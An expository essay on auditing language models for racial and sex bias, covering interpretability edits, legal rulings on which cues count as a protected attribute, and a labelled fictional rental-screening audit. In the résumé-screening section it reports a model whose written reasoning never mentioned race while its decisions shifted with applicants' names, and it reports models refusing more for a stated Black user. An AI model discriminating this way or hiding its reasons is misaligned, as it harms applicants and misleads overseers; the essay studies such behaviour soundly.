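All three edits leave everything at right angles to u unchanged. Removal sets every applicant's position along u to zero. Zero has no special meaning, and in this example it happens to be the average position of Black names, so removal is not neutral. A fourth edit, steering, adds a fixed multiple of u and so moves every applicant the same distance.

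A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a classifier that predicts the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and its weights form the direction. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains information about the group, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses that information requires editing it and checking whether the model's answers change.

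### An edit learned from names and tested on colleges

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the midpoint edit to four open-weight models that were screening real résumés for IT jobs. They varied the name and pronouns, and always told the models not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the models treated Black and white applicants almost alike. When the prompt also described the culture of the employer, Meta, all four favoured Black applicants, one of them by more than 11 percentage points. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

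They learned the directions from a separate set of invented decisions about people, then edited every token's activation at every layer. To test whether the edit would work for a different cue, they replaced the names on the résumés with membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The table gives the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate. A positive figure means that Black applicants had the higher interview rate.

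| Model | Names, before edit | Names, after | Colleges, before edit | Colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The edit therefore worked for colleges too, though a little less well. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may signal prestige or region as well as race. They consider the edit's success their strongest evidence that race caused the gap, because they had learned the direction without using these colleges. This is better evidence than finding similar gaps for names and colleges in a prompt experiment, because it suggests that both affect the decision through the same part of the activation.

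It is weaker evidence that this part represents only race. The edit also moved activations along a gender direction, so the race direction may not account for the whole effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the edit raised acceptance for both groups, from 48 per cent of applicants with white names and 59 per cent of those with Black names to 67 per cent of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but correction alone should have left the common rate between 48 and 59 per cent. The same model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the others lost about 1 point or less. With the short prompt, no model's average acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points, so an edit that looks harmless on one prompt can be disruptive on another.

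### A subspace trained on swapped names

A model may spread information about race over many directions, which together form a subspace. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used a method called distributed alignment search to look for such a subspace in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit or hire invented applicants with Asian, Black, Latino or white names.

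The search starts from a pair of profiles. In one of their examples, Scott applies to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, and Deandre applies to Northwestern with 1.61. The researchers first put Deandre's name on Scott's profile and record the model's answer. Then they restore Scott's name, run the profile again, and replace one part of its activation with the same part from Deandre's run:

H′ = P⊥H(Scott) + P H(Deandre)

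H is the activation, P picks out the part inside a candidate subspace, and P⊥ picks out the rest. Training adjusts the subspace so that the edited run gives the recorded answer as often as possible. In two dimensions, with Scott at (5, 5) and Deandre at position 1, this is the swap in the first table. The grades also differ, so a subspace that carried over Deandre's grades would often produce the wrong answer. The method therefore separates what the name conveys from the applicant's qualifications.

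In Gemma, the best subspaces gave the recorded answer in 85 per cent of test cases for admissions and 84 per cent for hiring. Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions on the same profile across the four races, on a scale from 0 to 50. For admissions, it fell from 13.54 to 5.75. The acceptance rate fell from 62 to 57.5 per cent for white names and rose from 49.75 to 62.75 per cent for Black names, so Black names were now accepted more often than white names.

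The edit failed badly on Llama's hiring decisions. The acceptance rate for Asian names dropped from 83 to about 20 per cent, the rate for white names rose from 50 to 84.5 per cent, and the bias score went up. The subspace Nguyen and Tan learned from one kind of Gemma prompt also transferred poorly to another kind.

| Where they used Gemma's admissions subspace | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in average acceptance (points) |
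|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring decisions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 |
| Admissions, with race stated and no name | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 |

Only the first row counts as a success, though removing a random subspace of the same size also lowered the score, to 3.95. In the second row, the score fell because the model rejected nearly everyone. In the third, replacing the whole activation with an average did almost as well, at 5.05, so the improvement is weak evidence about race. Oddly, a subspace learned from bulleted lists reduced bias in ordinary sentences from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptance.

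Stating race also reversed Gemma's preference. Gemma admitted white applicants most often when names implied race, but when labels stated race, it admitted 18.75 per cent of white applicants and 57 per cent of Black applicants. Even if a subspace had transferred perfectly, race would still not have had a single effect on Gemma's decisions.

Karvonen and Marks's edits transferred better from one cue to another, but they used much larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final token. Either difference could explain the results. An edit at one point leaves the name in the prompt, so the model may still pass information from it to the answer by another route.

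### What a direction learned from names contains

Distributed alignment search cannot isolate race any better than a name swap does, because it learns to reproduce the answers that the name swap supplies. If a name also conveys class, age or foreignness, and these affect the decision, a subspace that reproduced those answers perfectly would encode these attributes too. Nguyen and Tan's list of Asian names includes Haruto, Minjun and Li Wei, while the white list includes Connor and Molly. A model could tell these lists apart by how foreign the names sound.

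A difference of means has the same weakness. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first number represents race and the second represents class. White names in this sample average (4, 3) because they also sound richer. The midpoint edit moves both group averages to (2, 1.5), so it appears to succeed completely.

But the edit moves a white name that sounds poor from (4, 0) to (3.44, −0.42), and a Black name that sounds rich from (0, 3) to (0.56, 3.42). Their difference in race shrinks only from 4 to 2.88, and their difference in class grows from 3 to 3.84. The edit has neutralised the usual mixture of race and class rather than race alone.

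A researcher could instead learn the direction from names matched on class. An auditor picking names for a résumé faces the same choice, and in both cases it depends on whether assumptions about class are part of perceiving someone's race. If they are, the mixed direction may be the right one to edit.

An edit can also remove information the employer is entitled to use. One of the jobs in Nguyen and Tan's experiment is translator. If a model represents fluency in Spanish partly along the direction that separates Latino from white names, neutralising that direction would also remove some of the model's information about a real qualification.

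### Patients given a sex or race by patching

Researchers can avoid the unwanted associations of names by taking the activation from an explicit statement of the attribute. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another.

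When the researchers asked the model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 per cent were women. They then took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male", at least doubled it, and inserted it at one middle layer, at the name of the disease in the prompt. Every patient the model then invented was a man. An activation for the word "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer, had the same effect. The prostate activation, multiplied by five, also changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar occupations.

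An explicit label and a disease that only men get are very different cues, but their activations were interchangeable when this model chose a patient's sex. This is some evidence of causal consistency inside the model, though it concerns which sex the model writes about, not how it treats men and women. Race was harder to change. Patching a single layer had a weaker effect, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the model represents race across more layers.

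Ahsan and colleagues also took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. When they patched in a sex, the model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. Stating the sex in the prompt gave almost the same gap, 3.6 points. For race, patching gave a gap of 8.25 points between Black and white patients, and stating it in the prompt gave a gap of 4.3 points.

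The two figures for race may not really differ, since the patched gap is an average over four prompts, with a spread of 5.8 points either way, and the other figure comes from a single prompt. Even if they do differ, the larger one is not necessarily the more accurate measure of race's effect, because Ahsan and colleagues doubled the patched activation, which may represent race more strongly than an ordinary note would. The notes also describe real women, and removing pronouns leaves anything else that might indicate a patient's sex.

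### Representations of users

Several groups have looked for evidence that chatbots model their users. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B could identify a user's class, education, age and gender with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the user's messages, without any language model, scored in the same range. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and their wording revealed it. Llama may well have a model of its user, but the probe accuracies are little evidence of one, because a probe could reach them by picking up the wording alone.

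Steering gives stronger evidence if it has a good control. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes probes and steering for 13 user attributes in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for two classes of user, scaled to between 0.13 and 2.06 times the average length of an activation. At the upper end, an addition that large could change an answer simply by disrupting the computation, so the experiment includes random vectors for comparison.

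*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons that produce a model's guesses about a user's gender, country, occupation and religion. In the test, a user mentions a fact about themselves and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, so the model has to state its guesses. When the same user asks for salary advice, the model may not use those neurons, or may not guess at all.

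Researchers can also study the internal effect of a cue without deciding which part of the activation represents race. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of résumés that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. On average, the models given the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. In Olmo 3 32B, the researchers changed one label at a time and measured at each layer how far the activation moved towards choosing that candidate. By the final layer, the later training had shifted the effect of the label "Black" by 0.440 and that of "female" by 0.267 in the candidate's favour, and had shifted the effect of a disability by 0.083 against the candidate.

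Wang and colleagues trace a label's effect through to the decision without needing a theory of where the model stores race. But because they change the text, their result is about labels.

### Mappings that fit any network

Calling part of an activation "race" requires another mapping, a rule for translating activations into races. The test for such a rule is causal consistency, which means that changing the activation should have the same effect as changing the race in a simpler causal model of the language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the rule can take any form.

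Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Given these, a perfect mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, a rule with complete information about the input and the network can compute the algorithm's answer, then select an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the rule performs.

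Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Using a flexible mapping, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. A researcher using such a mapping could likewise wrongly conclude that a network represents race when it has never learned what any name suggests about race.

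Restricting the mapping helps. When Sutter and colleagues required the mapping to be linear, they found a close match only in the trained model. Their flexible mapping failed on names absent from its training. An auditor can therefore require a linear rule with few dimensions, test it on new names and prompt formats, and run the same search on a network with random weights for comparison. Nguyen and Tan's rule is linear, but its subspace has 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, which leaves it a good deal of freedom. It mostly failed on new formats.

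Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and there is evidence that they store some things nonlinearly. If race were one of them, a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a nonlinear search should be.

### Which internal variable is race

These restrictions rule out mappings that perform the computation themselves instead of finding it in the network, but more than one simple mapping can satisfy them. Race, class and foreignness might each have their own direction, and all three directions could pass every test on new names. To call one of them race, a researcher has to point to the prompts that produced it. Those prompts contain names, labels or colleges, and the decision to count them as Black or white is a stated mapping from cues to the attribute. The researcher makes that decision while assembling the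 training data, where readers are less likely to notice it.

Editing a model's activations has an advantage over editing the text. The text normally determines the activations, but a researcher can change them while leaving the text the same. The text and the activations therefore pass Woodward's test of independent fixability, whatever race turns out to be. The researcher can report that an edit along a particular direction changed the decision by a certain number of points, and others can check this without a theory of race.

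If names, labels, colleges and dialects all moved an activation along the same direction, and editing that direction closed the gap for every one of them, the model would have a single variable that responds to everything people call a sign of race. That would be much better evidence of consistency than a set of similar gaps. Results so far are mixed. Karvonen and Marks' edit carried over from names to colleges, but Nguyen and Tan's did not carry over convincingly from names to labels. None of these experiments edited a direction learned from names and then tested the edit on dialect, the cue that agreed least with the others in prompt experiments.

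Even a clean result would not settle whether dialect is part of race, because the activations are the same either way. For example, a model might have a direction that responds to names and labels but not to African American English. If an engineer neutralised it, the gaps for names and labels could disappear while the model still gave lower ratings to people who write in the dialect. The engineer would have corrected only some of the racial discrimination if dialect is part of race, but all of it if the remaining prejudice is only against a way of writing.

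## Court rulings and audit rules: which cues the law counts as the attribute

A judge deciding a discrimination claim must settle whether a name or a dialect is part of a protected attribute, a question philosophers can leave open. When a court treats rejection for some feature as rejection for sex or race, it states part of a cue-to-attribute mapping and publishes its reasons.

### Two ways to change an employee's sex

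Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to fire anyone "because of" sex but does not mention sexual orientation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) ruled six to three that firing people for being gay or transgender breaks this law.

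The majority applied the but-for test, in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It assumed, for the sake of argument, that sex means only the biological distinction between male and female. An employer who dismisses every gay employee treats four people as follows.

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Dismissed | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Dismissed |

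The majority changed Bostock's sex and kept his attraction to men. This moves him down the first column, where he becomes a straight woman and keeps his job, so in this comparison his sex made the difference. Justice Alito, dissenting, kept him gay instead, which means changing both his sex and the sex he is attracted to. This moves Bostock diagonally, where he becomes a lesbian and still loses his job, so in Alito's comparison his sex made no difference.

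Each comparison depends on a mapping. The majority treated orientation as a combination of a person's own sex and the sex they are attracted to, so an employer who acts on orientation acts partly on sex. Alito treated attraction to one's own sex as a single trait that men and women can share. He called the disagreement a "battle of labels" and thought the table resolved it, since same-sex attraction is the only thing the two dismissed employees have in common. Justice Kavanaugh, also dissenting, used the same four people to argue from ordinary speech. An employer hostile to women would dismiss the two women, while one hostile to gay people would dismiss the gay man and the lesbian, and most speakers would call these different kinds of discrimination.

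Sex and attraction pass Woodward's test of independent fixability because the table has a person for every combination of the two, and sex and orientation pass for the same reason. The three variables together fail because any two of them determine the third. Changing Bostock's sex therefore means changing either his attraction or his orientation, and the table doesn't determine which of those to hold fixed.

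The majority's best argument is about an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. As in the table, a woman who applies to be a mechanic is rejected, and so is a man who applies to be a secretary. Alito's diagonal comparison would therefore clear the employer, which hardly anyone would accept. Alito himself agreed that an employer who rejects everyone in an interracial relationship discriminates by race, even though the rule is the same for Black and white employees. He explained this by the history of bans on "race-mixing", so he relied on what the category has meant, not on the but-for test.

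The ruling also bears on how auditors average results. In the table, one employee loses his job because he is a man and another keeps his for the same reason, so with equal numbers in each column the average effect of sex is zero. The majority held that this is no defence, because Title VII protects individuals, and an employer who mistreats both men and women for their sex "doubles" its liability. An auditor who reports only an average gap can miss such a pattern. GPT-oss-120b often changed its answer between names, with almost as many changes in one direction as in the other, which may be an example unless the changes were noise.

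Auditors can also make one of the two comparisons by accident. In *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman discuss an example from the oral argument of two employees who each report having just married their partner Bill. If an application mentions a husband, an auditor who changes only the applicant's name from Anna to Adam makes the majority's comparison, and one who also changes the husband to a wife makes Alito's. Gaebler and colleagues avoided the choice by removing mentions of spouses from their teaching applications.

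### An employer who never learns anyone's sex

The judges also disagreed about a hypothetical employer who rejects applicants who tick a box saying they are gay, and who has a clerk remove anything that reveals their sex. Alito argued that an employer who doesn't know an applicant's sex cannot intentionally discriminate by it. The majority replied that an employer who rejected everyone ticking a single box for "black or Catholic" would still be discriminating by race or religion. It added that nobody could explain who should tick the gay box without using words such as "man", "woman" or "sex".

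If the majority is right, an employer's screening model could discriminate by sex without inferring any applicant's sex. Showing that discrimination by dialect is racial discrimination requires a different argument, because a linguist can define African American English by its grammar without mentioning race. A model that recommends lower salaries to people who write in it, without identifying them as Black, is therefore not applying a rule defined by race.

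### What the imagined woman keeps

In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) argue that the but-for test could not have decided the case. Whether a glass would have broken if its owner had not dropped it depends on what the owner would have done instead, such as holding it or throwing it at a wall. In accident law, a rule of conduct determines which alternative to consider. If a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child, the court considers what would have happened at 25, not at 70. Title VII has no such rule for deciding whether to compare a gay man with a straight woman or a lesbian. In *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, Eidelson likewise calls the Court's test "vacuous" unless it comes with principled criteria.

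Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann also object that both sides treat sex as a purely biological fact, separable from everything society attaches to it. Neither side explains whether the imagined woman keeps Bostock's voice, upbringing and habits. Employers usually react to their ideas of what men and women should do rather than to anatomy itself, and a biological definition leaves those ideas out.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an employer who bans religious symbols and dismisses a Christian for wearing a cross. By the majority's method, a Muslim who happened to wear a cross would have kept the job, so this is religious discrimination. By Alito's method, a Muslim in a headscarf would also have lost the job, so the employer objects only to religious observance. They think neither comparison can replace a decision about how much religious expression employers must allow their staff.

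Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore have courts decide first whether the employer's conduct was discriminatory, and only then whether the employee would have suffered the loss without it. They suggest that conduct is discriminatory if it acts on or reinforces harmful social meanings of a category or its place in a hierarchy. This makes the causal question definite, but courts must then decide what counts as harmful, and the nine judges would probably have divided again on that. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that they do not offer a full theory of discrimination.

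Mossé and colleagues agree that the majority's biological reading violates modularity as much as the dissent's does. Their four-value mapping treats same-sex attraction as part of gender because it doesn't conform to gender norms. The relevant comparison is then between Bostock and a straight man, who keeps his job, in the top row of the table. This leads to the majority's verdict for a different reason, and it requires a social definition of gender, which none of the opinions adopted.

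### A district and a country of birth

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the two kinds of discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in EU law. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably "on grounds of" that origin. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, and it can be lawful if sufficiently justified.

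The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ placed the meters in one district of the town of Dupnitsa about 6 metres above the ground, where residents could not read them, rather than at the 1.7 metres usual elsewhere. The company said this was because of tampering and illegal connections, according to Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015). Most of the district's residents were Roma. The complainant, a shopkeeper called Anelia Nikolova, was not Roma, according to the Traveller Law Database's entry on *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria*.

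The legal meaning of the district depended on why the company had used it. Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, explains that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen districts because most residents were Roma. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. The Court did not rule that living in a Roma district is the same as being Roma, and an auditor cannot learn the company's reason from a list of cues.

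CHEZ wanted the Court to compare Nikolova's district only with districts that had similar levels of tampering, but the Court compared it with the other urban districts the company supplied. The Court considered tampering only later, as a possible justification, and its press summary (2015) describes the high meters as apparently disproportionate even if the tampering was real. An auditor who adjusts for a difference between postcodes before comparing them makes the kind of comparison CHEZ wanted. The national court never had to apply the ruling because the company agreed to change the meters before judgment, according to the Open Society Foundations.

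Two years later, in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the same Court considered a Danish lender that demanded extra proof of identity from a car buyer. The buyer was a Danish citizen, but his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The lender demanded the extra proof from everyone born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as language, religion and culture, that country of birth alone cannot establish it, and that the lender's rule did not single out any particular ethnic group.

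The rulings are compatible because living in a mainly Roma district points to one ethnic group, whereas birth outside the EU is consistent with hundreds. Yet the lender's rule hardly affected ethnic Danes. A cue can therefore be good evidence that someone is not in the majority and still not count as ethnic origin, because it does not show which minority they belong to.

### Criteria that match a group exactly

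British courts apply a stricter test for when a neutral-looking criterion counts as the attribute itself. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so between the ages of 60 and 64 every woman qualified and no man did. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay, while his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

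Later courts describe this as exact correspondence between the criterion and the attribute. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery in Northern Ireland refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The Supreme Court found no direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, because people of any orientation may support gay marriage and the bakers would have refused the same message from anyone.

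Hardly any cue in a language model audit would pass this test. Only 89.1 per cent of respondents perceived even Lakisha Jackson, one of the most recognisable names in the surveys, as Black. Attending a women's college meets half of the test, since nearly all graduates of such a college are women but most women went elsewhere. However, the test matters only when the decision-maker uses a criterion other than the attribute itself. An employer who rejects Lakisha because she seems Black discriminates directly, whatever proportion of Lakishas are Black.

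Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination under British law. Most lawyers had treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, which a business can try to justify. British law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination, except in the case of age. Machine learning makes the boundary between the two harder to draw, because a model can combine many weak cues into a score that matches a group far better than any single cue does. A test that requires an exact match gives no guidance on how to treat a score that is right 97 per cent of the time.

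### Accents, names and hair

American rules on national origin come close to a written list of cues. In 1980, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, issued guidelines that cover people with the "physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. The guidelines also mention membership of certain organisations, attendance at certain schools or places of worship, and a name associated with the group. In *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a manager who insisted on calling an Arab employee "Manny". The court reasoned that names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity.

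The law treats accent only partly as a cue for national origin. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), the appeals court that later decided *El-Hakem* accepted that accent and national origin are often intertwined, but allowed the city to reject a Filipino applicant because its interviewers thought the public would struggle to understand his accent. An auditor who follows this ruling has to separate a penalty for being hard to understand from a penalty for sounding foreign. In written text, the penalty for being hard to understand should be small, since a model that can answer a message has understood it.

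Legislators sometimes change the mapping. In 2016 an appeals court held that an employer could refuse to hire a Black woman who would not cut off her dreadlocks, reasoning that a hairstyle can be changed even when people associate it with a race. But in 2019 California added hair texture and protective hairstyles, such as braids and locks, to its definition of race. Several other states followed, so a hairstyle mentioned on a form can count as part of race in one state and not in another.

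### Selection rates in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, takes a different approach. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and calculates for each group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

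For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but many employers use the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates of 6.45 and 9.65 per cent would give a ratio of 0.67.

This audit does not isolate any attribute, because it changes no names and holds no qualifications fixed. It therefore needs no theory of what race consists in and cannot violate modularity. The impact ratio also reflects the combined effect of every cue, including dialects and job histories that name swaps do not change. A low ratio could therefore reveal unequal results from a program that deletes names before scoring.

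The ratio cannot show why the rates differ. Berkeley's admission rates of 35 per cent for women and 44 per cent for men give a ratio of 0.795, just below the four-fifths line, although the gap disappeared within departments. The ratio can also miss discrimination. An employer who dismisses gay men and lesbians in equal proportions has a ratio of 1 for sex, and Local Law 144 does not require a breakdown by orientation, age or disability.

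The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the tool is. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 91 per cent of profiles and favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, a ratio of about 0.98. If an employer accepted 5 per cent of white applicants, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.58. Both ratios are correct, but an auditor who reports only one can make a model look almost fair or badly biased.

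### Workday and the rules on bias

Workday sells screening software to many large American employers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. The first plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a graduate of Morehouse, the historically Black college whose alumni network Karvonen and Marks used as a racial cue. An earlier ruling had rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. A disparate impact claim depends on unequal results, so Mobley does not have to show that the software responds to race itself.

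The federal government has withdrawn from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, which has expressly included disparate impact since 1991 and cannot be repealed by executive order.

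The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and therefore requires conformity assessments and continuing monitoring. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so where strictly necessary. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't prescribe a name swap or a selection-rate ratio, so developers have to choose their own test.

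Gao and colleagues present their name-swapping results as evidence about the premise of these rules, but the results are less closely connected to the rules than they seem. A model that shows no gap between names could still fail an audit under Local Law 144, or its user could lose a disparate-impact case, because both depend on outcomes for real applicants.

### Borrowing a mapping from the law

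An auditor can rely on the law for some decisions about cues and comparisons. The 1980 guidelines justify counting a name, a school or a way of speaking as a cue to national origin, and California's statute justifies counting hairstyles as a cue to race. The choice of comparators in *CHEZ* supports comparing whole districts before considering justifications. Courts and legislators made these choices in public and for reasons unrelated to any one model, so an auditor who adopts them is less likely to be suspected of picking a mapping to suit the results.

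Legal mappings provide little information, however, about the strength of each cue. No statute specifies how strongly a surname indicates an applicant's race, or whether a name and a dialect should count equally. Court cases also usually concern one cue, whereas a prompt may contain a dozen. African American English fits the rules especially poorly, because the guidelines tie language to national origin and most of its speakers are Americans by birth and descent.

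The mappings also conflict across borders. A prompt stating that an applicant was born in Bosnia is a direct cue to a protected attribute under the American guidelines, which cover a person's place of origin. Under *Jyske Finans*, the same statement does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A company that tests one model for both markets would have to score the same pair of answers under two mappings.

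## A worked audit with a stated mapping

Suppose a company sells landlords a language model that reads rental applications and answers "approve" or "reject". An auditor wants to know whether the model treats two racial groups, A and B, alike. The company, the groups and every approval rate in this example are fictional.

Each application has a short message to the landlord and a form listing the applicant's income, rental history and references. The auditor makes two versions of each application that differ in one cue to the applicant's group: an explicit label, the name, the dialect of the message or the current postcode. The form gives only initials unless the auditor is testing names, and the message is in formal standard English unless the auditor is testing dialect.

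Human landlords do seem to act on the last of these. Hofmann and colleagues cite American studies in which people who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get housing appointments in mostly white areas than in mostly Black or Mexican American ones.

The model gives these results:

| Cue | Group A approved | Group B approved | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Name | 60% | 59% | −1 |
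| Dialect | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Postcode | 60% | 56% | −4 |

This example assumes that the auditor sent enough applications to rule out chance, which in practice takes many. If the two versions are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 applications in each version and about 1.4 with 10,000. Comparing the two versions of each application directly usually narrows the margin.

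### Four mappings of the same results

A mapping determines which of these cues count as a change of group. The auditor takes the simple average of the effects of those cues as the effect of group, and measures inconsistency as the largest distance between that average and any cue's effect. The tolerance is 2 points. For label and name, the average is (2 − 1) / 2 = +0.5, and each effect is 1.5 points from it, which is within the tolerance.

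| Cues in the mapping | Average effect | Inconsistency | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Label and name | +0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Name, dialect and postcode | −4.67 | 4.33 | No |
| All four | −3 | 6 | No |

This measure follows the August 2025 version of the paper by Mossé and colleagues, in which a mapping is approximately consistent if the average lies very close to almost all of the individual effects. The rental audit requires the average to lie very close to all of them, because with four cues, one exception would be a quarter of the evidence.

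The two narrow mappings pass because they require less agreement. The first has only one cue, whose effect is also the average, so its inconsistency is always zero and passing is no evidence that names can stand in for the group. The second passes even though the model favours group B when given the label and disfavours it when given the name. Its average of +0.5 suggests a slight preference for group B, which is misleading because the preference reverses with the name. An auditor who wants to avoid this can also require all the effects to have the same sign.

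The wide mappings include the cues with the largest effects on the model's scores, and they fail. The all-cue average of −3 is arithmetically correct, but one dialect lowers an applicant's score by 9 points and a label raises it by 2. The auditor should report the four effects separately rather than a single "effect of race". This does not clear the model of bias, because the dialect penalty remains.

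### An informal message in standard English

In the dialect test, the group B messages were both informal and in dialect, while the group A messages were formal. To find out how much of the penalty comes from informality, the auditor writes informal messages in standard English for group A. The model approves 54 per cent of them.

Informality therefore lowers the result for group A applicants by 6 points. Compared with equally informal messages, the dialect has an effect of 51 − 54 = −3 points rather than −9. If the mapping excludes informality from the definition of the group, the three cues other than the label have effects of −1, −3 and −4. Their average is −2.67, and the name is furthest from it, at 1.67 points, so a mapping that failed is now within tolerance.

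The model's answers are the same as before, and someone who counts casual spellings as part of the dialect can keep the −9 and the failed mapping. The control is also incomplete, because the auditor never sent a formal message in group B's dialect. If the model approved 60 per cent of those, the dialect would matter only in informal messages. The widest mapping, which includes the label, still fails with the control, with an average of −1.5 and an inconsistency of 3.5.

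In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences about topics such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", but refusals fell almost to zero when the request came in African American English. Two cues for the same group thus moved refusals in opposite directions. However, the dialect request began with "Yo", while the comparison request was a plain instruction in standard English. The experiment had no informal request in standard English, so the drop in refusals could come from the dialect, the casual tone or both.

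### Applications with more than one cue

A mapping also has to cover applications whose cues point to different groups, and the rental audit contains some. The dialect test used formal standard English as the cue for group A. In the name test, the group B version paired a group B name with a message in formal standard English. If formal standard English counts as group A's dialect, every group B application in the name test had mixed cues, and the auditor needs a rule for which cue determines the group.

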